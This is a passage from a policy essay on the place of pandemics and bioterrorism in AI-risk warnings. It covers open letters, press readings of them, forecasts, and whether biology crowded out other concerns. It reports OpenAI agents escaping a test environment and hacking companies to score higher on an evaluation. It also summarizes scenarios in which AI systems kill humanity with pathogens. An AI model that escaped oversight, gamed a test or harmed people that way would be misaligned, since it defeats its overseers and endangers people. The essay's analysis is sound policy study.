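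- Misuse: people cause a pandemic with help from AI.
- Loss of control: an AI system that nobody can stop uses a pathogen to kill people.

These roles call for different evidence. The comparison is a judgment about priorities, and someone can make it without believing that AI will ever be involved with viruses. A warning about misuse depends on what attackers can do with AI, and a warning about loss of control depends on whether AI systems will develop dangerous aims and find the means to act on them.

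### The statement of May 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement on AI and extinction. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories declared in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, together with "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

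The sentence mentions pandemics only as a comparison. The signatories do not claim that AI would cause a pandemic, or that a pandemic could kill everyone. A disaster can fall far short of extinction and still be "societal-scale", as COVID-19 clearly was.

Signing the statement does not require believing that extinction from AI is as likely as a pandemic. To use invented numbers, someone might think that AI has a 0.1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people and that there is a 25 percent chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million. The expected deaths are 8 million from AI and 7.5 million from the pandemic, so that person could sign the statement while thinking the pandemic 250 times as likely.

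The wording doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, how soon, or what anyone should do about it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a long menu of proposals "dilutes the message", and that the short text was meant to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks. Meyer (2023), *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, also quotes him as saying that with a longer statement "people might object to small details". The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives another aim, to show how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. The organizers' forum post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expresses the hope of bringing extinction "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme.

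Meyer, less charitably, thought the lack of detail attracted company leaders because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do. Both explanations may be right, since a text that commits its signers to nothing is easier to sign. A virologist worried about terrorists and a computer scientist worried about superintelligence could both agree with it, so the signatures don't show how many signers feared an AI-assisted pandemic.

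In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks also draws a lesson in foresight from pandemics, which he says "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". That may be true of the public, but American officials had rehearsed a smallpox epidemic in the Dark Winter exercise of 2001 and were still underprepared in 2020. If the comparison holds, early warnings about AI could be widely known and still have little effect.

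### How the press and politicians read it

Roose stayed close to the text, reporting that the signatories wanted AI considered a risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars". Other reports treated the claim about priority as a claim about how dangerous AI is. TechTarget reported that the statement "bluntly equates the danger" of AI with that of nuclear war and pandemics. The news story *AI poses risk of extinction, tech leaders warn in open letter* made the strongest claim, that AI might threaten humanity's survival as much as nuclear war or a pandemic like COVID-19 does. The statement contains no probabilities, and COVID-19 killed less than half a percent of humanity.

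This reading appears in the center's own press release, whose headline puts the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", as well as in news coverage such as Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*.

Pandemics also quickly went from being a comparison for AI risk to being a way AI might cause extinction. Roose noted that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining" how AI would cause the disruption they warned of, so journalists asked. Bova, in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, quotes an email in which Hendrycks told CBS MoneyWatch about "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI", including bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. Hendrycks was careful to write "societal-scale", and the press release lists malicious use among "immediate AI risks", separately from the threat to human existence.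 But the article is about extinction, and a reader could easily conclude that hundreds of experts had warned of AI-made plagues that would end humanity, when the statement they signed mentioned pandemics only as a comparison.

Politicians used the sentence to support plans they already had. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted it to the European Parliament that September. In the same passage, von der Leyen (2023) called for quick adoption of the AI Act, proposed a global expert panel on AI like the one on climate change, and offered start-ups time on Europe's supercomputers, none of which was specific to extinction.

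Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, discussed biological weapons separately from the comparison with pandemics. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he warned first that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and then that terrorists and criminals could exploit AI. He next turned to losing control of AI, "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", and quoted the statement there. He therefore took the statement to be about loss of control, which its text does not specify. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over this risk. The headline of The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) attributes the comparison to Sunak and omits his view that the risk was unlikely.

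### Three other open letters

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its main text mentions propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization", but not pandemics or bioweapons. Biology appears only in a footnote about technologies that society has paused before, including human cloning and gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily.

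Here biology is a precedent for restraint rather than an example of danger. The Future of Life Institute developed this comparison nine days after the letter in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), which describes how scientists halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms and then agreed on safety rules at Asilomar, California, in 1975. The same page cites the 2022 drug-discovery study as evidence that malicious people can misuse AI. The institute put neither example in the main text that people signed.

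The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A paragraph of context lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to "national security risks and even potential human extinction". The paragraph does not name bioweapons, though they would fit under national security. The institute later reported almost 65,000 signatures, from people as different as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

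In "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government on July 28, 2026, to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not yet ask for a slowdown. They feared that companies would soon automate AI research and that progress would outrun anyone's "ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The full text, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, mentions neither biology nor extinction.

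Its timing helps explain why. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The signatories could therefore cite a real incident instead of a hypothetical pandemic. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws supported pacing in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), and they too wrote about models "going rogue" and the threat to digital infrastructure.

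| Text | Main concern | Biology in the text | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Extinction, cause not given | Pandemics | Comparison of priority |
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Propaganda, jobs, loss of control | Gain-of-function research, in a footnote | Precedent for a pause |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Superintelligence | None | None |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Automated AI research that nobody controls | None | None |

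None of the four texts mentions bioterrorism, although it comes first among the misuses of AI in most of the lists that AI-safety writers publish. The Center for AI Safety's statement gives no cause of extinction. The remedies in the other three are a pause, a ban and the tools for a possible slowdown, which mainly address AI that people might fail to control. Dario Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier" days after Anthropic published its position on open-weight models, in which he warned that people could misuse models for "cyberattacks or biological attacks" (Willison, 2026). He sensibly chose the danger to suit the policy, since bioterrorism is a better argument for restricting open weights than for pacing automated research.

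Mowshowitz approved of the letter's vagueness because he thought it was necessary to get so many signatures. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, objected that a phrase like "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the replacement of humanity. In his essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that listeners take the threat more seriously when a speaker states it without embarrassment. If he is right, people who soften a warning about extinction into one about terrorists may gain less than they expect.

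### Stories in which an AI uses a pathogen

Pathogens kill people in two of the best-known stories about loss of control. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published online in April 2025, has two endings. In the darker one, AI systems run much of the economy and control large numbers of robots by 2030. They no longer need people, who are in the way, so they kill almost everyone with biological weapons and then use drones to hunt down the survivors.

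*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, includes a longer story about an AI called Sable that escapes from the company that made it. Sable causes a plague, which does not kill everyone. It leaves people dependent on AI for treatment, and machines make up for the shortage of workers. Humanity dies out later, after Sable has developed much more powerful technology.

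Neither story has a terrorist, and neither would change much without the virus. Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers that their story is only one way events might go. They argue that an AI much more capable than people, with aims that conflict with human survival, would find some way to win. They compare this to a beginner playing a strong chess program, who can predict the loss but not the moves. Soares wrote a shorter version of the story in his critique of "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz quotes. In that version, self-copying data centers multiply until they cover the continents and crush humanity, and biosecurity is mentioned only in passing.

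Readers of an extinction scenario probably find a plague easier to imagine than a technology nobody has invented, particularly after COVID-19. In the plot, a plague also gives a system that exists only on computers a way to harm people before it has an army of robots.

Because Yudkowsky and Soares treat the pathogen as replaceable, proof that no virus could kill everyone would refute only one scene, and they could write another. But evidence about biology can't do much to support their argument either. Their case depends on whether developers will build such a capable system, whether its aims will conflict with human survival, and whether it could act in the physical world before people stopped it. The alternatives to a virus all depend on the same three assumptions, so a long list of possible weapons adds less to the probability of extinction than it may appear to.

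To cause extinction, the terrorist's virus in warnings about misuse would have to kill everyone by itself, whereas the disease in *AI 2027* only has to kill most people because drones kill the rest.

### From catastrophe to extinction

A pandemic would have to be extraordinarily bad to kill everyone. Suppose a disease infected 99 percent of the world's 8 billion people and killed 99 percent of those infected. It would kill about 98 percent of humanity and leave about 159 million survivors, more than the current population of Russia. The world's population when farming began is thought to have been under 10 million.

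To cause human extinction, a pandemic would have to meet several conditions at once. The disease would have to reach remote islands, ships at sea and Antarctic research stations, including places that had cut themselves off after hearing of the outbreak. It would have to kill practically everyone it infected, even though people's immune systems vary. Medicine and physical protection would have to fail almost everywhere. Any survivors would have to be too few or too scattered to have children and feed them. Releasing several diseases might kill more people, but the most isolated communities could still escape all of them.

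There is little historical evidence on whether a pandemic could cause human extinction. The Black Death killed between a quarter and half of Europe's people, and the population eventually recovered. Disease may have wiped out a species of rat on Christmas Island around 1900, after ships brought in black rats. If so, disease can cause extinction, but that whole species lived on one small island.

A pandemic could also be existential if farming, medicine and government collapsed and never recovered, even with millions of survivors. The risk of such a collapse is harder to judge than the number of deaths, because nobody has seen a global collapse or knows how long recovery would take.

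The best-known estimates of existential risk from pandemics are in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 10,000 from natural ones, compared with one in ten from unaligned AI. In his view, then, nearly all the existential risk from disease comes from engineered pandemics. He presented the figures as rough personal judgments that could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

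Under Ord's division of risks, an epidemic that terrorists cause with a chatbot's help would presumably count as an engineered pandemic, while the extermination in *AI 2027* would count as a catastrophe from unaligned AI. His one in ten estimate is for unaligned AI, so it does not measure the risk of AI-assisted bioterrorism.

The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that Ord offers too little evidence for a figure as high as one in 30. An attack would have to meet demanding conditions to cause extinction, and Ord does not work through how it would do so. One reason to leave out such detail is that it might help an attacker, but without it readers have to take the number largely on trust, as senators did with Anthropic's private tests.

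A tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 gives some idea of how much careful people disagree. The institute asked specialists in each risk, and superforecasters, for the chance of two outcomes by 2100. One was a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and the other was extinction or something very close to it. These are the medians, beside Ord's estimates:

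| Event | Ord, existential catastrophe | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen, catastrophe | Not given | 3% | 0.8% |
| Engineered pathogen, extinction | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| AI, catastrophe | Not given | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI, extinction | 10% | 3% | 0.4% |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because Ord's estimates include unrecoverable collapse and extend slightly further into the future. For engineered pathogens, the specialists' and superforecasters' estimates differed by a factor of about 4 for catastrophe but 100 for extinction. They therefore disagreed mostly about whether a catastrophic pandemic would kill everyone.

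The superforecasters thought a catastrophic pandemic was 80 times as likely as an extinction-level one, but an AI catastrophe only about five times as likely as extinction from AI. The difference makes sense if they thought an AI, unlike a virus, could deliberately keep pursuing survivors after the first disaster. These are ratios of group medians, so they may not match what any one forecaster believed. The tournament also took place before ChatGPT was released, and such long-range forecasts cannot be checked for decades.

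### What goes wrong when the roles are mixed

A chatbot outscoring 94 percent of virologists on a test does not establish that AI could cause human extinction, even if an engineered pandemic could kill billions. Such a pandemic could leave billions alive. The score is evidence of the chatbot's knowledge, but only weak evidence about terrorists, since the novices in the Boston laboratory trial did no better at the full set of tasks with AI. It is not evidence that an AI system would escape control, because the chatbot was answering its users' questions as intended.

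The opposite mistake is to treat evidence about loss of control as evidence about bioterrorism. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in 2026, which is direct evidence that developers do not fully control their systems. A politician would be wrong to cite the incident as evidence that untrained people could now make a virus, because no novice was involved and the agents were attacking computers.

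Doubts about one role that pandemics play in these warnings can also be wrongly applied to another. The Boston trial is a good reason to doubt that the chatbots of mid-2025 could turn novices into bioterrorists, but it doesn't justify dismissing Yudkowsky and Soares, because the AI they imagine would not depend on a beginner's lab skills. Both their argument and any rebuttal to it need other evidence.

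Choosing the wrong role can also lead to the wrong safeguard. In 2023 the pause letter called on companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Even if every company had agreed, GPT-4 would have stayed on the market, and it was one of the chatbots the MIT students questioned about pandemic viruses that year. The pause might have allowed time to work on controlling future systems, but it would not have changed GPT-4's answers. Training GPT-4 to refuse more questions would have made it somewhat less useful to a terrorist but done nothing about a future system with aims of its own.

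Some measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, could stop both a terrorist and an escaped AI that had to buy from the same suppliers. In *AI 2027*, though, the AI systems already control factories and robots by the time they turn on people, so a supplier's checks would no longer stop them.

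## Whether bioterrorism crowded out other AI risks

Warnings about bioterrorism crowded out another AI risk only if that risk got less attention, money, research or regulation than it would have without them. Testing this requires a comparison with a hypothetical history in which people worried about AI after 2022 but seldom mentioned viruses, so a large share of attention or money going to biology is only weak evidence of crowding out.

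Suppose, with invented numbers, that funders spend $100 million on AI risks in one year, $20 million of it on biology. Three years later they spend $300 million, half of it on biology. Biology's share has risen from 20 to 50 percent, but spending on all other risks has also grown, from $80 million to $150 million. Whether biology crowded out those risks depends on what funders would have spent on them had nobody mentioned bioweapons. If they would have spent $200 million, the other risks lost $50 million. If they would have spent only $100 million, and alarm about bioweapons made the whole budget grow, the other risks gained $50 million.

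Telling these cases apart would take counts of grants, staff, papers and safety tests for each risk, before and after 2023, at philanthropic funders, government AI institutes and AI developers. It would also take a comparison group, such as funders who never took up the bioterrorism example. The evidence people cite is much cruder. VentureBeat reports that the effective altruism movement funds AI security "especially in the biosecurity space", which suggests a tilt toward biology but doesn't show which risks, if any, lost funding as a result. Most of the backing for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab is credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which the companies might not have given to any other cause. Speeches are also a poor guide to budgets. American federal biosecurity spending peaked in 2024, but officials kept talking about AI-assisted bioweapons.

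In September 2026, the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* still treated the effects of such warnings on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. The evidence is therefore mostly indirect, and its strength depends on what bioterrorism is said to have displaced. Different critics have named present harms, the power of AI companies, loss of control, and the rest of biosecurity.

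### Present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* responds to the editorial and notes that the White House and Downing Street were by then discussing existential risk. *AI and the falling sky* argues that headlines about existential risk distract from whether AI's benefits and dangers are shared fairly. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* also calls for a return to present concerns, including military misuse. According to the 2026 review, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues say that influential plans for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around documented social and environmental harms.

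According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The paper itself adds that the usual list of immediate harms also fails to describe what AI may do to people in poorer countries.

These critics all object to talk of existential risk, but a terrorist using a chatbot is a different danger. The Lords committee lists cyberattacks and terrorist content among near-term security risks. Extending the critics' complaint to bioterrorism would require separate evidence.

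There is a little evidence that bioterrorism crowded out other AI risks. In July 2023 Amodei asked senators to concentrate on medium-term dangers, chiefly biological ones, instead of the present harms of bias, privacy and misinformation, but most of the senators asked about other things. The *International AI Safety Report* also dropped bias and privacy from its 2026 edition and kept biological weapons, though a United Nations panel may have taken up the missing subjects.

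*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint about distraction into three claims: that the warnings coincide with some effect, such as more hype and investment, that they cause it, and that the effect pulls attention from present harms. The paper questions all three. For example, ChatGPT may have caused the investment boom, which may then have caused the warnings. But the paper concedes that technology executives could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and promote self-regulation.

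The total attention given to AI can also grow. An editor who runs a story about chatbots and viruses may next want one about chatbots and hiring, and cut a story about housing to make room.

It is also unclear how much attention present harms would have received without the warnings about bioterrorism. The Federation of American Scientists describes a 2021 analysis that found four prominent stories about AI in government and public debate: an arms race, killer robots, a world without work and an economic gold rush. Bias and surveillance were not among them, and neither was bioterrorism. Critics have a stronger case that warnings about bioweapons displaced concern about jobs, because job losses were already a leading subject.

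### Experiments on distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk from AI changes what people worry about. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

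Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. If existential stories distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table gives the differences in points.

| Rating of immediate harms | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
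| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 10 | Not reported | Not reported | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen, 1 to 10 | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven differences are in the opposite direction from what the distraction theory predicts. The researchers had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and after they adjusted for multiple comparisons, only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant. The drop of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, fell just short of significance and did not recur in the third study, which was larger. The 95 percent confidence interval for impact in that study, calculated from the reported p-value, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large fall is unlikely.

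The headlines about existential risk made participants think AI was more capable of causing an existential disaster, but every group still considered immediate harms more likely.

These are good experiments on a narrow question. They measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, not after three years of news coverage. Rating scales also let people rate every risk as serious, while a legislator with limited time or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose among them. Hoes and Gilardi did not test messages about bioterrorism, and the existential risk they describe is AI systems escaping human control. Messages about a terrorist starting a plague might have a different effect, perhaps because they would remind people of COVID-19. A closer test would use bioterrorism headlines and ask participants to divide a fixed sum among several risks.

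Warnings about existential risk or bioterrorism from AI probably do not make the public care less about AI's present harms. The evidence for this is fairly good for warnings about existential risk but only suggestive for warnings about bioterrorism.

The effect on institutions is harder to judge. Testing rules that named biological weapons also covered similar dangers. Biden's executive order also required developers to report on software vulnerabilities and self-replication, and the EU's code of practice includes cyberattacks and loss of control. Neither set of tests covered bias, surveillance or lost jobs, although other sections of Biden's order dealt with workers, civil rights and privacy. The tests could have included these harms. According to an essay in TIME, independent audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also catch AI systems that evade control.

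How people define the field may matter more than any one example. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that people often define AI safety as wholly or mainly about catastrophic harm, and argues against sharply separating such harm from other harms. A grant program that used the narrow definition would reject research on biased hiring software even if nobody had ever warned about bioterrorism. The claim that the focus on bioterrorism took funding or regulation away from present harms is therefore unproven, and the evidence for it is weak.

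### Corporate power and the funding of policy staff

Another complaint is that stories about terrorists and extinction keep lawmakers from asking why a few companies have so much power. Leach argues that industry witnesses made strict regulation seem futile to senators, though her analysis doesn't mention bioweapons. *AI and the falling sky* describes a conflict of interest when technology leaders run the public debate about ethics.

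Politico made this complaint most concretely in October 2023. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in *Fortune*, summarized Politico's report that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, each had a fellow, as did Senator Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that the network would turn Congress away from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms". The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay for such staff.

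One source of fellows is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon's answer to the criticism is essentially its purpose, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes as trying to give government more people who understand new technology. A source told the Washington Examiner that the fellows' views vary widely. Some of the people VentureBeat interviewed were deeply worried about effective altruism's billionaire money, but others thought that longer-term risks belonged in the Washington debate.

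Both sides may be right about the fellows. Congress needs technical staff, and a donor who pays for them can influence which subjects come up without giving anyone instructions. Most Horizon fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, and an office that takes one on will probably hear more about risks that involve both fields. Blumenthal was the senator most interested in AI and viruses, but his fellow's résumé isn't enough to credit the fellow for that interest, because it doesn't show what advice Blumenthal received. Researchers could learn more by comparing what offices with and without fellows worked on before and after the fellows arrived.

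There were also ties outside Congress. VentureBeat had earlier noted that Jason Matheny, the RAND president who had warned Congress about AI and bioweapons, was also on a trust that chooses part of Anthropic's board. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, but his listeners were entitled to know about the connection.

In 2026, political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump called the safety movement "doomers" and accused it of promoting rules that would favor Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic holds that governing AI well requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. The industry's groups thought the warnings would bring too much regulation, whereas the critics in Politico thought they would spare technology companies from it. Both could be partly right if the resulting rules were easy for Anthropic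 to follow and hard for its rivals.

Corporate lobbying is a simpler explanation for weak rules on corporate power. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's figures, about 24 times Horizon's seed money. That spending covered many subjects besides AI, so the comparison is rough. But the companies had the means and motive to resist such rules even without warnings about bioweapons.

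People who warn about bioterrorism have also raised concerns about power. The *Overview* covers the concentration of power in the same chapter as bioterrorism. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that the campaign group Humans First grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety that had early funding from Open Philanthropy. The article also quotes a press release attacking "Big Tech billionaires".

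The conflicts of interest are well documented, but the evidence that the bioterrorism example drew attention away from corporate power is weak. It consists mostly of funding ties, and Hawley raised concerns about both bioweapons and corporate monopolies at the same hearing.

### Loss of control

Some people who fear losing control of AI worry about the opposite, that bioterrorism made the message too mild. MIRI came close to saying so in 2024, when it told the senators behind the Romney framework that they had left out AI systems that act on their own. Soares, its president, has argued more generally that people who play down the danger persuade fewer listeners. Both objected to leaving out the larger danger, not to mentioning bioweapons.

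The Romney framework, which omits loss of control, is the best evidence for the claim that bioterrorism crowded out other AI risks. Amodei's testimony shows how such an omission could happen. He recommended that policymakers address nearer risks partly as "practice" for more distant ones, and if lawmakers stopped after the nearer risks, they would never address loss of control.

Most of the important texts also covered other risks. Biden's executive order, SB 1047, SB 53 and the EU's code of practice all cover loss of control alongside biological weapons. The best-known warning of 2023, the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, does not mention terrorism. Legislators might also have ignored both dangers if they had not had an example they could picture.

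In April 2026, members of a House subcommittee worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected customers because it could apparently break into banks and government agencies. The Office of Rep. Dave Min reports that they also asked about federal workers giving chatbots sensitive data and about pornographic images of real people, so concern about hacking had not displaced discussion of present harms. One witness, Robert Atkinson of a technology think tank, said of AI, "I don't think it's going to kill us", and then asked for substantial federal funding for safety research.

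The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which did not mention biology, came about a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins that July. Other fears could hardly have taken over so quickly if bioterrorism had used up the public's capacity to worry about AI disasters. Biology even received more attention in White House briefings afterward, apparently because of the alarm about hacking.

News coverage can change in a week, but research on how to control AI takes years. Some of that research might have started sooner if officials had heard less about bioterrorism in 2023, though it is unknown whether the research suffered. The charge that bioterrorism crowded out other AI risks is right about the Romney framework and wrong about the laws and rules that governments adopted. The evidence for both judgments is fairly strong because the texts are public.

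### Chatbots and the rest of biosecurity

Lentzos and colleagues argued in 2024 that the debate about AI and biology had narrowed biosecurity itself. They wrote that much of the security discussion had concentrated on the large language models behind chatbots. They welcomed the money and initiatives the debate had produced, but feared "an overly narrow threat focus". They wanted governments, independent experts or a scientific body under the Biological Weapons Convention to make structured assessments that also considered why people choose biological weapons.

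In their account, AI may have brought new money into the field but spread it across too few kinds of work. Crowding out is more plausible here than in the news, because specialists are in shorter supply than news coverage. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Oliver Stephenson writes that few people can keep up with both AI and biology. Testing chatbots leaves these specialists less time to work on DNA screening or vaccines.

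The same report is also evidence against the charge. The Future of Life Institute paid for it, and one of its staff wrote a background paper for it that covers laboratory accidents, risky pathogen research, and protein design as well as chatbots. Experts at the meeting behind the report thought safeguards on AI models were necessary but not enough. They saw more immediate promise in measures outside the models, such as screening DNA orders, and also wanted better monitoring and preparation for outbreaks. The report also cites Lentzos and colleagues' article.

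But three of the meeting's five policy options are about testing, studying or restricting AI. The other two are DNA screening and better coordination within government. Together, the options cover more than chatbots but less than biosecurity as a whole, as one would expect from a meeting about AI. The meeting took place in 2025, after the criticism, so it can't show that the 2023 debate was balanced.

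More attention would not necessarily have fixed the neglected parts of biosecurity. BioWatch, the American program that samples city air for signs of a biological attack, has struggled with false alarms, often set off by harmless, naturally occurring microbes. Too much interest in chatbots also seems unlikely to have caused the later federal cuts to biosecurity.

This version of the charge is the best supported as a description of public debate in 2023 and 2024, when the headlines and the most-cited exercise were about chatbots. There is little evidence that it holds for funding or research. American policy suggests the opposite, since DNA screening outlasted the reporting duties for AI developers.
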